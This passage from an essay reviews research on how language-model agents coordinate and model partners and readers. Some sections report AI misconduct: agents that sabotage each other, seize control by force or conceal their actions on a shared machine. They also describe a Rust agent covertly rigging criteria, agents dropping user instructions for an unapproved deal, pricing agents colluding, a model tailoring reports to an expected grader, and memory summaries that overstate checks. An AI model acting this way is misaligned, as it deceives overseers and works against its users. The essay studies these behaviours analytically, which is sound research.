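Information that only one agent reports is sometimes wrong. In another experiment by Anthropic, an agent chose between options such as two routes, relying on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the truth. When the rate of lying was raised, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A model that believed every report might do well on hidden profiles but would do badly here. Mythos 5 did well on both, which suggests that it was weighing what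 it heard.

### Two halves of a maze

Sharing a fact is of little use if the other agent misunderstands it. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, a study first posted in November 2025, tested this with mazes on a six-by-six grid. Each of two agents sees a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents can talk however they like for up to 50 turns, but they have to agree on every move. Their score is

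score = (a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues also gave each model the task alone, once with the complete map and once with both half-maps, which is the same information a pair has between them. About half of the 32 models were nearly perfect with the complete map, and about a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. Almost all did worse still when they worked with a copy of themselves. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88 with its copy, GPT-4.1 scored 0.55 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39.

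In one failed exchange between two copies of Grok-3, the first gave positions as (row, column) and the second read them as (column, row). Each assumed the other used the same order, and neither noticed the mismatch because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same either way.

For some pairs, it also mattered which model spoke first. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 started and 0.62 if it went second. Grok-3 mini and GPT-4.1 scored 0.82 when Grok started and 0.66 when GPT-4.1 did. The order made no difference for o3 and GPT-4.1, which scored 0.76 either way.

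The opening messages may explain this. o3 listed the contents of its map cell by cell, explained its coordinates, and asked about the cells it couldn't see. GPT-4.1 mini described the two cells next to the start and asked what its partner saw. When GPT-4.1 mini opened by proposing a step to the right, o3 mostly followed this approach and did not describe its whole map.

Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write only the first message before a copy of GPT-4.1 mini took over. This raised the weaker pair's score substantially, even though o3 had seen only half the maze and couldn't have known the route. The later o3 joined the weaker models' conversation, the less it helped. A good opening gives the partner what it needs to interpret everything that follows. But o3 may just be thorough by habit, in which case its message would have worked equally well without any thought about its partner.

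The problem persisted in newer models. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) used similar mazes but scored them more strictly, counting only those in which every move was right. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it worked alone with the full map. Two copies that each had half the map and could send each other unrestricted messages solved almost none.

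Shi and colleagues suggest that agents should exchange probabilities instead of just their preferred moves. Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing between X and Y, and what Alice knows makes X 70% likely to be right. Bob has a fact that lowers this to 55%; a different fact would have raised it to 85%. If Bob reports only his preference, he says "X" in both cases, and Alice learns nothing. If he says "55%", she can work out which fact he has and combine it with another fact of her own, which lowers the probability to 45% and makes Y the better choice. Similarly, when an agent only votes for West City, the others can't tell that it knows something they don't.

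In the mazes, however, the probabilities models stated were often no more useful than moves given without probabilities. Correcting them with a small program trained on other mazes at least doubled the success rate after four rounds. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule against going up or left did about as well, because the right move in these mazes was down or right 97% of the time. Much of its improvement therefore came from the layout of the mazes rather than from better communication.

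### Mistaking a colleague for an opponent

The agents discussed so far shared a goal, but Anthropic also tested agents with different goals. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program on a shared machine, each in a different language. None knew the others existed. Each ran for up to four hours, and Anthropic repeated the experiment 120 times per model.

Each agent found that something kept undoing its work. The cause was another agent with an equally legitimate instruction, but every model Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were getting in its way on purpose. The agents began to obstruct each other and protect their own work, and some disguised what they were doing.

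It is surprising that copies of one model made this mistake, because predicting a partner by asking "what would I do?" would have worked here. An agent could have asked what would make it behave like the others, and answered that it would do so if told to. The method fails when the partner knows less, as with Sally and her marble.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: one agent shut the others out by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict never ended. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both from early 2026, ended by force or not at all. Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells code-checking software, reports that 61% of the Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of the Opus 4.6 runs ended by force. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

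That figure covers only how the runs ended. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often shut the other agents out at first and reversed this later. In one run, while Mythos Preview was still considering shutting the others out, it noted that doing so might harm "real colleagues", so it had recognised that they might be colleagues before it decided to treat them that way.

In many of the peaceful endings, the agents apologised, cleaned up and asked for a person to step in. Some Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest, and the losers gave way. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen doing so. It was reasoning about what the others would believe and using this to get its way. The losers abandoned their users' instructions to honour a deal that no user had approved.

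### Choosing what every copy chooses

Copies of a model also have trouble anticipating one another when they are not in conflict. In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a game together, 30 agents started at the same time, and each had to name its branch (a separate line of work in the shared code). Eighteen chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

The name was sensible for an agent working alone, but an agent that expected the others to reason as it did would have added something of its own, such as a number. Copies in the Schelling task often failed to make the same choice when they needed to, while the agents here accidentally chose the same name when they needed different ones. To succeed in either task, they would have had to consider how the choice looked to the other agents.

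The same thing happened elsewhere. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other. When agents had to share a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, they all tried to get ahead by sending requests constantly, which works only if the others don't do it too. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

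Similarity can also make it easy for agents to agree. In a pricing game, three to eight sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit, agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will come from different companies and have different histories.

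### Building a game together

In a longer test, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. They had a discussion forum and a shared codebase. Anthropic measured how many of the agents' proposed changes made it into the final program, and how much each agent worked on files that others had also written.

Anthropic's second measure is the average share of each file that other agents wrote, across the files an agent worked on, with more weight given to files the agent mostly wrote. For example, an agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another scores about 0.13, while an agent that wrote only a fifth of a single file scores 0.8.

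Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but kept getting in each other's way. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got their changes accepted. All the resulting games were bad, and it made little difference whether Anthropic assigned roles, appointed one agent as chief executive or let the agents organise themselves.

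Keeping to one's own files is not necessarily a failure, since human programmers divide up work for the same reason. But an agent that does this rarely has to consider what the others are doing, so a high completion rate is weak evidence that it can. Sonnet 5's result is better evidence of coordination, but the model could have achieved it by checking carefully for conflicts, without much insight into what other agents know or want.

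Some work needs little coordination. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, with a forum where they could divide up the work and review each other's findings. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the areas that both searched, the two methods used about the same amount of text per flaw.

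### Notes that nobody reads

These experiments lasted hours, whereas the AI Village, a project run by the research initiative AI Digest, has kept a group of agents running for more than a year. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) is an outside observer's account of it. The village now has 27 agents, which share a group chat, email and documents, and work eight hours a day on goals such as running online shops.

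The agents write a lot down, but they often put information where others could find it without telling the agent that needs it. They write guides for newcomers but don't point newcomers to them, so the newcomers don't know that the guides exist. They also record lessons that they later have to learn again.

Agents also fail to pass on what their own later sessions need to know. An agent regularly condenses its memory, and the next session starts from the summary. The summary tends to keep conclusions but lose the doubts and reasoning behind them, so a partial check may be recorded only as "I checked the document thoroughly". Other agents then build on these notes without being able to tell how unsure the writer was.

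The Village is not a controlled experiment, and Kozobarich's account does not show how often these things happen or which models do them most. The account is still useful because nobody designed the gaps in the agents' knowledge, whereas in a hidden-profile task someone has arranged for each agent to hold a decisive fact. Agents in the Village have to notice for themselves that they have something to pass on.

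### Is considering other minds what makes the difference?

Anthropic suspects that agents can coordinate on their own only if they consistently consider what others think and how they will react, and have the judgement to stop and turn to a person when a situation is ambiguous, even if they could carry on.

The evidence that agents fail to consider each other's goals comes largely from the conflict over the Python program. Anthropic attributes the escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to this failure, which it says occurred repeatedly. That is plausible, but the escalation is also the main evidence of the failure. In Ackerman's game, Opus 4.6 almost always recognised which of two teammates had missed a change, so it could keep track of another agent's view when the game required it. It may be worse at inferring goals than knowledge, or it may not consider either while working on a task. Anthropic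 leans towards the second explanation. It says that all its models understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that consensus can mislead, but lacked the disposition to act on this without prompting.

The second component could explain much of the improvement by itself. An agent that always stopped when someone else was changing its files would reach many truces without knowing what the others wanted. The Rust agent also shows that a model can reason carefully about other minds and still use its conclusions for its own ends.

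Telling the three agents at the start what instructions the others have would be one way to test whether Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 fought mainly because they failed to work out the others' goals or because they were unwilling to give way or ask. They would stop fighting in the first case and continue in the second.

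## Does modelling the partner make a team work better?

Modelling a partner means keeping track of what it knows, wants or is doing to predict what it will do next. Stronger models mention their partners more often and also do better in teams, but the first may not cause the second. When researchers have told models to think about their partners, the gains have been small or hard to separate from the effects of other changes, and in the largest of these experiments the teams did worse. Teams have benefited more reliably from information about the partner, differences between the agents and a good way of organising the work.

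A model may predict its partner well and do the job well simply because it is good at most things. To find out whether predicting the partner improves the work, researchers have to vary only how much the agents consider each other, and few experiments manage this.

### Notes for a bomb-disposal team

*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023), an early test of models as teammates, had three agents search five rooms for five bombs. Each bomb has one to three coloured stages, which the team must cut in the right order, and each agent carries cutters in only two of the three colours. An agent sees only the room it is in, and learns what its teammates have found only if they tell it in the message each can send every round. The team has 30 rounds and earns 10 points per stage, up to 90.

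Li and colleagues had teams of GPT-4 agents play a game in which they earned all 90 points but took 28.3 rounds on average. The average fell to 12.3 rounds when each agent kept a written record of what it believed about the game, such as the colours of a bomb it had inspected. A program trained specially on the game averaged 11.0. With the written record, the agents also correctly said whether a teammate knew something 80% of the time, up from 60%.

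The team could have been faster because the record improved the agents' memory, rather than their theory of mind. The record held only the agent's own knowledge of the rooms and bombs, not what its teammates believed. Without it, an agent could see only the rules and the last two rounds, so it forgot what it had found earlier. With it, the share of invalid actions fell from 28% to 14%. Better memory could also explain the improvement in theory of mind, since an agent that has forgotten who visited Room 5 can't say who knows what is in there. The averages also come from only three games each. Li and colleagues suggest adding teammates' knowledge to the record, which would test more directly whether theory of mind makes a team faster.

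### Seeing, sharing and predicting

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, an October 2026 study, came closer to separating the possible causes. A simulated human and a robot, each controlled by its own copy of a model, do household jobs such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. Both know the layout of the house but have to find the objects, and they can't send each other messages. The experiment switches three things on and off independently:

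- Seeing: while the two are in the same room, each gets a description of what the other is visibly doing, such as "Picking apple", and of the objects the other can see at that moment.
- Sharing: when they are in the same room, the software merges everything they have learned about where objects are and what state they are in. The merged record doesn't show which of them learned what.
- Predicting: before choosing its own action, each agent has to name the other's next action.

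Szlatincsán and colleagues ran all eight combinations on 1,000 tasks with four models, none among the strongest of October 2026. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, first without prediction and then with it.

| What the agents get | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither seeing nor sharing | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
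| Sharing | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
| Seeing | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Each configuration ran only once, so differences of a point or two mean little. Seeing the partner barely changed how many tasks the agents completed, but it cut the share of actions spent moving objects unnecessarily from 44% to 33% for Gemini and from 38% to 28% for DeepSeek. Sharing instead shortened the tasks by about a quarter for the same two models, because the agents no longer searched for things their partner had already found.

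The smallest model did worse with sharing alone. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that it couldn't interpret changes in its record when objects moved with no sign that the partner had moved them. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits with the model doing best when it could also see the partner's actions.

In a further test, the two Llama models always had the location of every object. About 94% of the smaller model's wasted effort remained, and 86% of the larger one's. Most of the duplicated work therefore came from failing to divide up the job, and predicting the partner's actions ought to help with that.

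Predicting the partner's behaviour lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2 to 7 points, even though the agents usually duplicated less work. Szlatincsán and colleagues think the agents sometimes left a job undone because they expected the partner to do it.

Predictions of the partner's next action were too poor to rely on. The best model named the right kind of action about a third of the time, and less than half the time even when it had the location of every object. More lenient scoring also accepts the partner's current action, so an agent can do well by describing what it sees. If the partner is carrying a cup to a table, for example, lenient scoring accepts "walking to the table" as well as "putting the cup down".

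DeepSeek's results suggest that accurate predictions matter. As the robot got more information about its partner, its accuracy under the lenient scoring rose from 28% to 49%, and the loss from predicting shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4. Gemini followed this pattern only loosely, and the Llama models didn't follow it at all. So the experiment shows that making agents commit to bad predictions hurts them, but not whether good predictions would help. The instruction to predict may also have hurt agents in other ways, since it came with a longer prompt and they had to fit both the prediction and their own plan into 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) per decision.

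In the same experiment, the correlation between mentioning the partner and succeeding is weak evidence that thinking about the partner leads to success. Without the instruction to predict, the robot mentioned its partner in 10% of its decisions when the smallest Llama model controlled it and in 39% when DeepSeek did, and the four models ranked in the same order for mentions as for success. But with the instruction, agents mentioned their partners in 55–100% of decisions and completed fewer tasks.

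Szlatincsán and colleagues therefore warn against treating better coordination, frequent mentions of the partner or leniently scored predictions as evidence that a model attributes mental states. An agent that sees its partner pick up an apple can fetch something else without modelling its partner's beliefs. Once two copies of a model have the same information about the objects, each can predict the other by working out what it would do itself, as Sarah the chimpanzee may have done.

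### Thinking one step further than the partner

An agent that reasons well about its partner may still fail if the partner is reasoning in the same way. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the example of two drivers who meet on a narrow road and both swerve to the same side. They argue that success depends on how well the depth of one agent's reasoning fits the depth of the other's.

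They call this depth the order of theory of mind. An agent of order 0 treats its partner as part of the situation and doesn't consider what it is thinking. An agent of order 1 assumes that its partner is of order 0, works out what it will do, and chooses the best reply. An agent of order 2 assumes that its partner is of order 1, and so on. If aₖ is the action that an agent of order k chooses, then

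aₖ = best reply to the aₖ₋₁ expected from the partner

In their simplest game, two agents choose A or B at the same time for 15 rounds. Both get 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same, so each can score at most 75. Each agent remembers the previous round, where both might have chosen A, for example.

| Order | Reasoning | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | My partner's choice was A, so B is the one that differs | B |
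| 1 | My partner will switch to B, so I should stay | A |
| 2 | My partner will expect me to switch and will stay with A, so I should switch | B |

Two order-1 agents both stay with A for the whole game. Two order-0 agents both switch to B, then both switch back to A. An order-2 agent does no better with an order-0 or order-2 partner, because the two switch together. Only agents whose orders are one apart choose differently.

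Mu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, and ran each pairing 30 times. Pairs one order apart scored 75, and all other pairs scored 0. In a harder game, where two cooks share a small kitchen, pairs one order apart took 44 to 51 steps on average to make and deliver a soup. The other pairs took 84 to 100, where 100 counts as failure. Deeper reasoning alone did not help, since two agents of order 2 scored no better in the simple game than two that ignored each other's thinking.

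Prediction may also have hurt the household teams because Szlatincsán and colleagues always switched it on for both agents, so each could leave a job to the other. Switching it on for only one agent would show whether this was the problem.

An agent usually doesn't know how deeply a new partner reasons, so Mu and colleagues built one that tries to find out as it plays. In every round, it takes four steps:

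1. It imagines three versions of its partner, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and works out what each would do now.
2. It picks one of the three predictions, based on how well each version has done so far.
3. It chooses the action that fits that prediction best.
4. It sees what the partner really did and marks down every version that was wrong.

They tried two rules for the second step. Under "Follow-the-Leader", the agent uses the version with the fewest mistakes. Under "Hedge", each version starts with a weight of 1, which the agent multiplies by about 0.37 each time that version is wrong. The agent then picks a version at random in proportion to the weights. If versions 0 and 2 have each been wrong once and version 1 has always been right, the weights are 0.37, 1 and 0.37, so the agent has a 58% chance of picking version 1 and a 21% chance of picking each of the others.

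Follow-the-Leader and Hedge both scored at least 70 out of 75 with partners of a fixed theory-of-mind order. When two adaptive agents played together, Follow-the-Leader scored 0 and Hedge scored 68. Two Follow-the-Leader agents adapt in the same way at the same time, so they keep making the same choice. Hedge agents choose partly at random, so they eventually make different choices.

So these pairs succeeded because of randomness, not better reasoning about the partner. In the A-or-B game, the two agents only need something to tell them apart, and agreeing in advance that the first player always takes A would work just as well. The 30 agents that had to name their branches had this problem too when 18 of them chose the same name.

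The fit between orders also mattered less when there was more than one good reply. When Mu and colleagues added a third option, C, and made the model's choices more random, pairs that had scored 0 scored 41 to 66, while pairs one order apart scored 47 to 74. In the kitchen, the adaptive agents averaged 48 to 49 steps across a range of partners, compared with 56 to 65 for fixed-order agents. But a program that had learned the game through practice also averaged 49, and the adaptive agents mostly classified that program as order 0. The program may have coordinated just as well without modelling its partner.

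### Ten agents and one sum

Giving agents different characters can also make them differ from one another. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, aiming to make their guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't talk or see each other's guesses, and they didn't know the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

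Suppose the target is 203. If all ten agents guess 20, the total is 200 and too low, and if they all guess 21, it is 210 and too high. Ten identical agents can alternate between these guesses forever. They succeed only if some behave differently, for example if seven guess 20 and three guess 21.

Riedl compared three prompts. The first explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. The success rate with GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly between the prompts over 600 games. The table shows the percentage of successful groups for the other four models.

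| Model | Plain prompt | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 71 | 58 |

The third prompt, which combined personas with an instruction to think about others, helped the three more capable models compared with the plain prompt, but not the smallest. Most or all of that gain came from the personas. Adding the instruction gained the larger Llama model 2 points, which could be chance, and the other three models did worse with it than with personas alone.

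The instruction did change how GPT-4.1 agents behaved. In more groups, some agents guessed consistently higher than others. Riedl also measured how much information the guesses of any three agents carry about the group's error in the next round. They carried almost none under the first two prompts and significantly more under the third, which suggests that the agents' behaviour had become more closely linked. Riedl estimates that the change in coordination raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points, but the estimate is just short of statistical significance.

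It didn't matter which personas a group had or how varied they were. This supports, but doesn't prove, the idea that the personas helped simply by making copies of a model behave differently.

Thinking about the others could also hinder the agents. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in loops, deciding that they should guess the midpoint, then that they should adjust to the others, then that this was no longer the midpoint. Some recognised that the other guesses might have changed but had no way of finding out. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it, which was sensible because more reasoning could not have told them what the others had guessed.

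### Organising the work instead

If agents do better when they behave differently from one another, people can also arrange this by giving them different jobs. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 1 December 2026) applied ideas from research on human organisations to GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model. On 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, agents working independently solved 8 (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and an organisation that worked in phases solved 18 (78%).

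According to Lattimer and colleagues, a simple team tends to settle on one line of reasoning too early. They instead have agents explore alternatives, then have a team check each promising answer. This could prevent some of the early agreement that hurt groups in the hidden-profile task, even if no agent notices that its colleagues agree for the same bad reason.

The same model solved more than twice as many problems when people organised its copies differently, so a team's success is weak evidence that its members model each other well. But the comparison didn't vary how much the agents considered one another, so it doesn't show that partner modelling is useless. An agent may check a colleague's proof better if it works out what the colleague was assuming. More checking may also mean more computation, and the gap between the simple team and the phased organisation is only five problems.

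*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* does control for computation.

In this 2026 paper, teams of agents use a few dozen practice problems to learn how to assign roles, take turns and pass on information. On five sets of mathematics and physics problems, the teams averaged 66.7%. Their strongest member averaged 48.8% alone, and 58.7% when it could use as much computation as the whole team. Extra computation can't explain the remaining 8 points, though the learned routines may include some attention to what teammates are thinking. Across eight sets of problems, teams gained most where agents could recognise correct reasoning once one of them had produced it.

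Agents can also benefit from working as a team without assigned roles. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents working on the same task write to a shared folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team solved as many puzzles as four times that number of agents working separately. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents sharing a folder shrank a program for recognising handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, while the best agent working alone got it down to 3,160. An agent that posts every breakthrough where the others can read it doesn't need to work out who lacks it. However, independent agents could do better when computation was scarce or when there was no clear measure of progress.

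The best arrangement also depends on the task. Lattimer and colleagues had the same ten agents work either as one group or as separate teams, and choosing the better arrangement for a task improved results by up to 13 points.

The designers of a multi-agent system can specify what agents must tell each other, so that the agents don't have to work it out themselves. In *Maestro* (2026), a system for writing computer-checked proofs, an agent that fails to prove a step must report why: the step may be false, the agent may need more guidance, or the plan behind the step may be wrong. A coordinator that sees the whole proof then decides what to do. The agent doesn't have to realise that, without the report, the coordinator couldn't tell a false step from a hard one. With Claude Opus 5, the system proved 34 of 48 recent research theorems, compared with 19 for the same model in Anthropic's ordinary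 coding software. The two systems differ in other ways as well, so the reports may account for only part of the gain.

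## Do models judge what a human reader or user knows?

Some recent Claude models write to people as if the reader had followed the whole job. The models can usually do better when asked, so they seem to have the ability but not use it by default. But most of the evidence is informal and comes from Anthropic's reports on its own models.

### A reader who already knows

In a section of informal observations called "Impressions", Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes the model's default style as dense and technical, with shorthand and references to things the model assumes the user knows and remembers. Some users found this quick to read, while others struggled to work out what the model meant.

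The model attributed the problem to "modelling a reader who already knows what I know", and wrote that often no such reader exists. It added that it could usually fix the problem when asked but kept repeating it. Another copy wrote that the model seemed to have a richer picture of its own mind than earlier models had, and "a thinner model" of the reader's.

The model's account of its own writing suggests the curse of knowledge, in which a writer assumes readers know what the writer knows, but this account is weak evidence. Anthropic gave copies of the model access to staff discussions about it on Slack, a workplace chat service, and asked them to describe the model's behaviour. The copies gave consistent answers, but all of them could read what staff had already said. A model that had read a few complaints about dense prose could give this explanation without any insight into how it writes.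 Anthropic also warns that the model tends to tell overly neat stories and that these observations may not hold in other settings.

The users' complaints are stronger evidence than the explanation. Anthropic also reports that, in its own programming with the model and in some outside testing, notes the model left in code tended to mention details a reader wouldn't know. Several engineers said checking the model's work had become the bottleneck, and notes like these make checking slower. But Anthropic doesn't say how many people complained or how often the problem occurred.

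In personal conversations, the same model seemed perceptive. Staff compared its advice to a trusted friend's, and it sometimes made uncannily accurate guesses about the motives of people it had never talked to. A model may therefore be much better at judging what people feel than what they know. This may be because people's messages usually show when they are upset but rarely show what they haven't read.

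### The same complaint in later models

The complaint did not come up with every later model. Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists the main themes in feedback from people who tried the model before its release, and dense writing is not among them. The corresponding list in Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, does include it. Users reported that the writing was hard to follow in places and that the model explained less of its ongoing work unprompted. The lists give no frequencies, so they can't show whether the problem grew or shrank. Anthropic also says that some of the feedback doesn't match its own measurements.

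A model can write dense prose for reasons other than misjudging the reader. The blog post *What We Can Learn From Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) criticizes Fable 5 and Opus 5 for cramming short, curt points into paragraphs. It attributes this partly to the system prompt, Anthropic's standing instructions to the model, which discouraged bullet points. That instruction may well explain the cramped paragraphs, but it can't explain why a model would mention something the reader has never seen.

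Models may also learn to write for someone other than the user. Anthropic uses another model to grade some of the work a model does in training, and it looked for internal signs that a version of Mythos 5 expected such grading. When researchers suppressed those signs in coding exercises, the model was less likely to flag minor choices as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or announce that it was following instructions. At least part of what it told the user therefore seems to have been meant for a grader.

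This experiment did not measure how dense the prose was, and the signs were much weaker in real use than in training. Making the training exercises look more like real use also reduced the three habits, although the model still expected a grader almost as much as before. So the expectation of a grader only partly explains even those habits.

### Why long jobs make the error likely

In its guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic warns that after many steps the model can write in chains of arrows, go deep into technical detail and refer to thinking the user never saw. One would expect this, because during a long job the model learns facts and makes up short names for things it mentions repeatedly. It can use those names as easily as ordinary words because its context also contains what they refer to, but the user may have seen only the original request.

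In conversation, a listener who doesn't understand a new name can ask about it at once, as the woman did with "have a car?". Nobody asks while an agent works overnight, so by morning it may have used a name a hundred times without any sign that the reader won't understand it.

Anthropic saw this kind of language drift while training Mythos 5. The model would start a card puzzle in ordinary language, then slide into invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis until its reasoning was incomprehensible. This happened in most attempts that involved long reasoning, though the card puzzle was the worst case Anthropic found. The model typically returned to a more normal style just before answering a person or using a tool.

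The model therefore treats a message to a person differently from its own notes. But changing style is easier than working out which terms the person hasn't seen before. For example, "The second pass is complete" is a normal sentence, but someone who never heard of the first pass won't understand it.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why does Claude seem to make abstract things into actors* suspects that models have become specialised in solving tasks within a single context, which limits the language they use. This is speculation, but it makes sense. If training rewards a model for solving a task and nobody else needs to understand its notes, training does little to encourage wording that others can follow.

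Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that illegible or misleading reasoning was less common in these models than in Mythos 5, though slightly more common than in Opus 5. That doesn't show that the reports people read also became clearer.

Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5 that its final message is for someone who saw none of the work. The model should begin with the outcome, then explain the one or two things it needs from the user as if they were new, and drop the names it made up while working. To keep the message short, it should leave out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, instead of squeezing everything into fragments.

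This instruction tells the model what the reader has and hasn't seen, rather than just telling it to be clear. If models resemble people here, Tullis and Feder's results suggest it should work better than just asking for clarity. Anthropic says the instruction reduces the problem but gives no figures.

### One report, written twice

Suppose a charity is holding a dinner and wants to email the invitations on Friday. The manager asks an agent to combine two guest lists overnight. In the morning, she finds this report:

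> Pass 2 complete: 412 ghosts → merged, 38 Type B held. March batch still patchy but non-blocking. Dropped surname rule after Okafor. Good to send once you confirm B.

Every statement in it is true. "Ghosts" are people who appeared on both lists, and "Type B" are people with two different email addresses. The "March batch" is a group of entries without telephone numbers. The "surname rule" merged people who shared a surname and a street address, until the agent noticed that it had combined a mother and daughter named Okafor into one guest. The agent worked all this out overnight, and the manager doesn't know any of it.

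She might reply "confirmed", thinking she is approving the invitations. The agent could take this as permission to use the first address it has for each of the 38 people, and some of them would never hear about the dinner.

A better report would be:

> The guest list is ready except for 38 people, and I need a decision about them before Friday. Each has two email addresses listed, and I can't tell which one they still use. I can write to both, but then some people will get two invitations, or you can pick one for each person in the sheet called "Two addresses". I merged the other 412 duplicate entries.

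This version is more than twice as long, but the manager can act on it immediately. It leaves out the telephone numbers and the Okafors because neither affects the invitations. Better grammar alone would not have helped, because "The Type B entries are awaiting your confirmation" is a complete sentence but is just as useless to her.

### Working out what a person wants

People also leave things out, and the model then has to work out what they want. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested this with a task called Instruction Inference, a game on a small grid. A simulated person wants a particular gem but doesn't say which. Coloured doors block the way, and each needs a key of the same colour. The person takes a few steps and gives an instruction, and the agent has to infer which gem the person wants and help them get it.

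In one example, the person walks up to a red door and asks for the red key. The gem they want is behind both that door and a yellow one, so the agent should bring both keys. In another, the person asks for "the red key" when there are two, one locked behind a blue door. They are walking towards a blue key, so the agent should fetch the red key it can reach. Only 56% of the people who tried this scenario worked out the person's goal.

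Of the 20 scenarios, eight had clear instructions, six had incomplete instructions, and six had ambiguous ones. Saad and colleagues gave them to three models from 2024 and early 2025, once with each of two prompts. One prompt contained two worked problems and gave almost the same information that 52 students received when they took the agent's role. The other contained seven worked examples and extra rules, including one telling the model to infer the desired gem even if the instruction was unclear. The table shows how often, in per cent, each got the goal right and how often its whole plan was correct.

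| Agent | Goal, two examples | Goal, seven examples and rules | Plan, two examples | Plan, seven examples and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 85 | 25 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 80 | 55 | 70 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Students | 80 | – | 71 | – |

Saad and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can perform about as well as people holds only when the models get help that the students didn't have. With almost the same information, the best model understood the goal in 12 of the 20 scenarios (60%), compared with 80% for the students. DeepSeek-R1 might have done better with more room to reason, since each answer was limited to 512 tokens. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o understood the goal in only one more scenario than DeepSeek-R1.

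The longer prompt had a large effect, similar to that of reminding models what Mary knew about the mouldy crisps. But the seven examples may have taught the models other things, such as to check for a second door, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from thinking about the person.

The game also barely tests judgments about what the person knows. The agent sees the whole map, and once it has guessed which gem the person wants, it can find the necessary keys by planning a route. Real users often leave out things that the model can't see. In the case of the clinic with the faulty calendar, the model couldn't have worked out from the code that the user wanted the stored records left alone. If the user hadn't mentioned it, the model would have had to ask.

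### When to ask

Asking has a cost, because it takes up the user's time and may hold up the work. A simple rule is that a model should ask when

p × L > c

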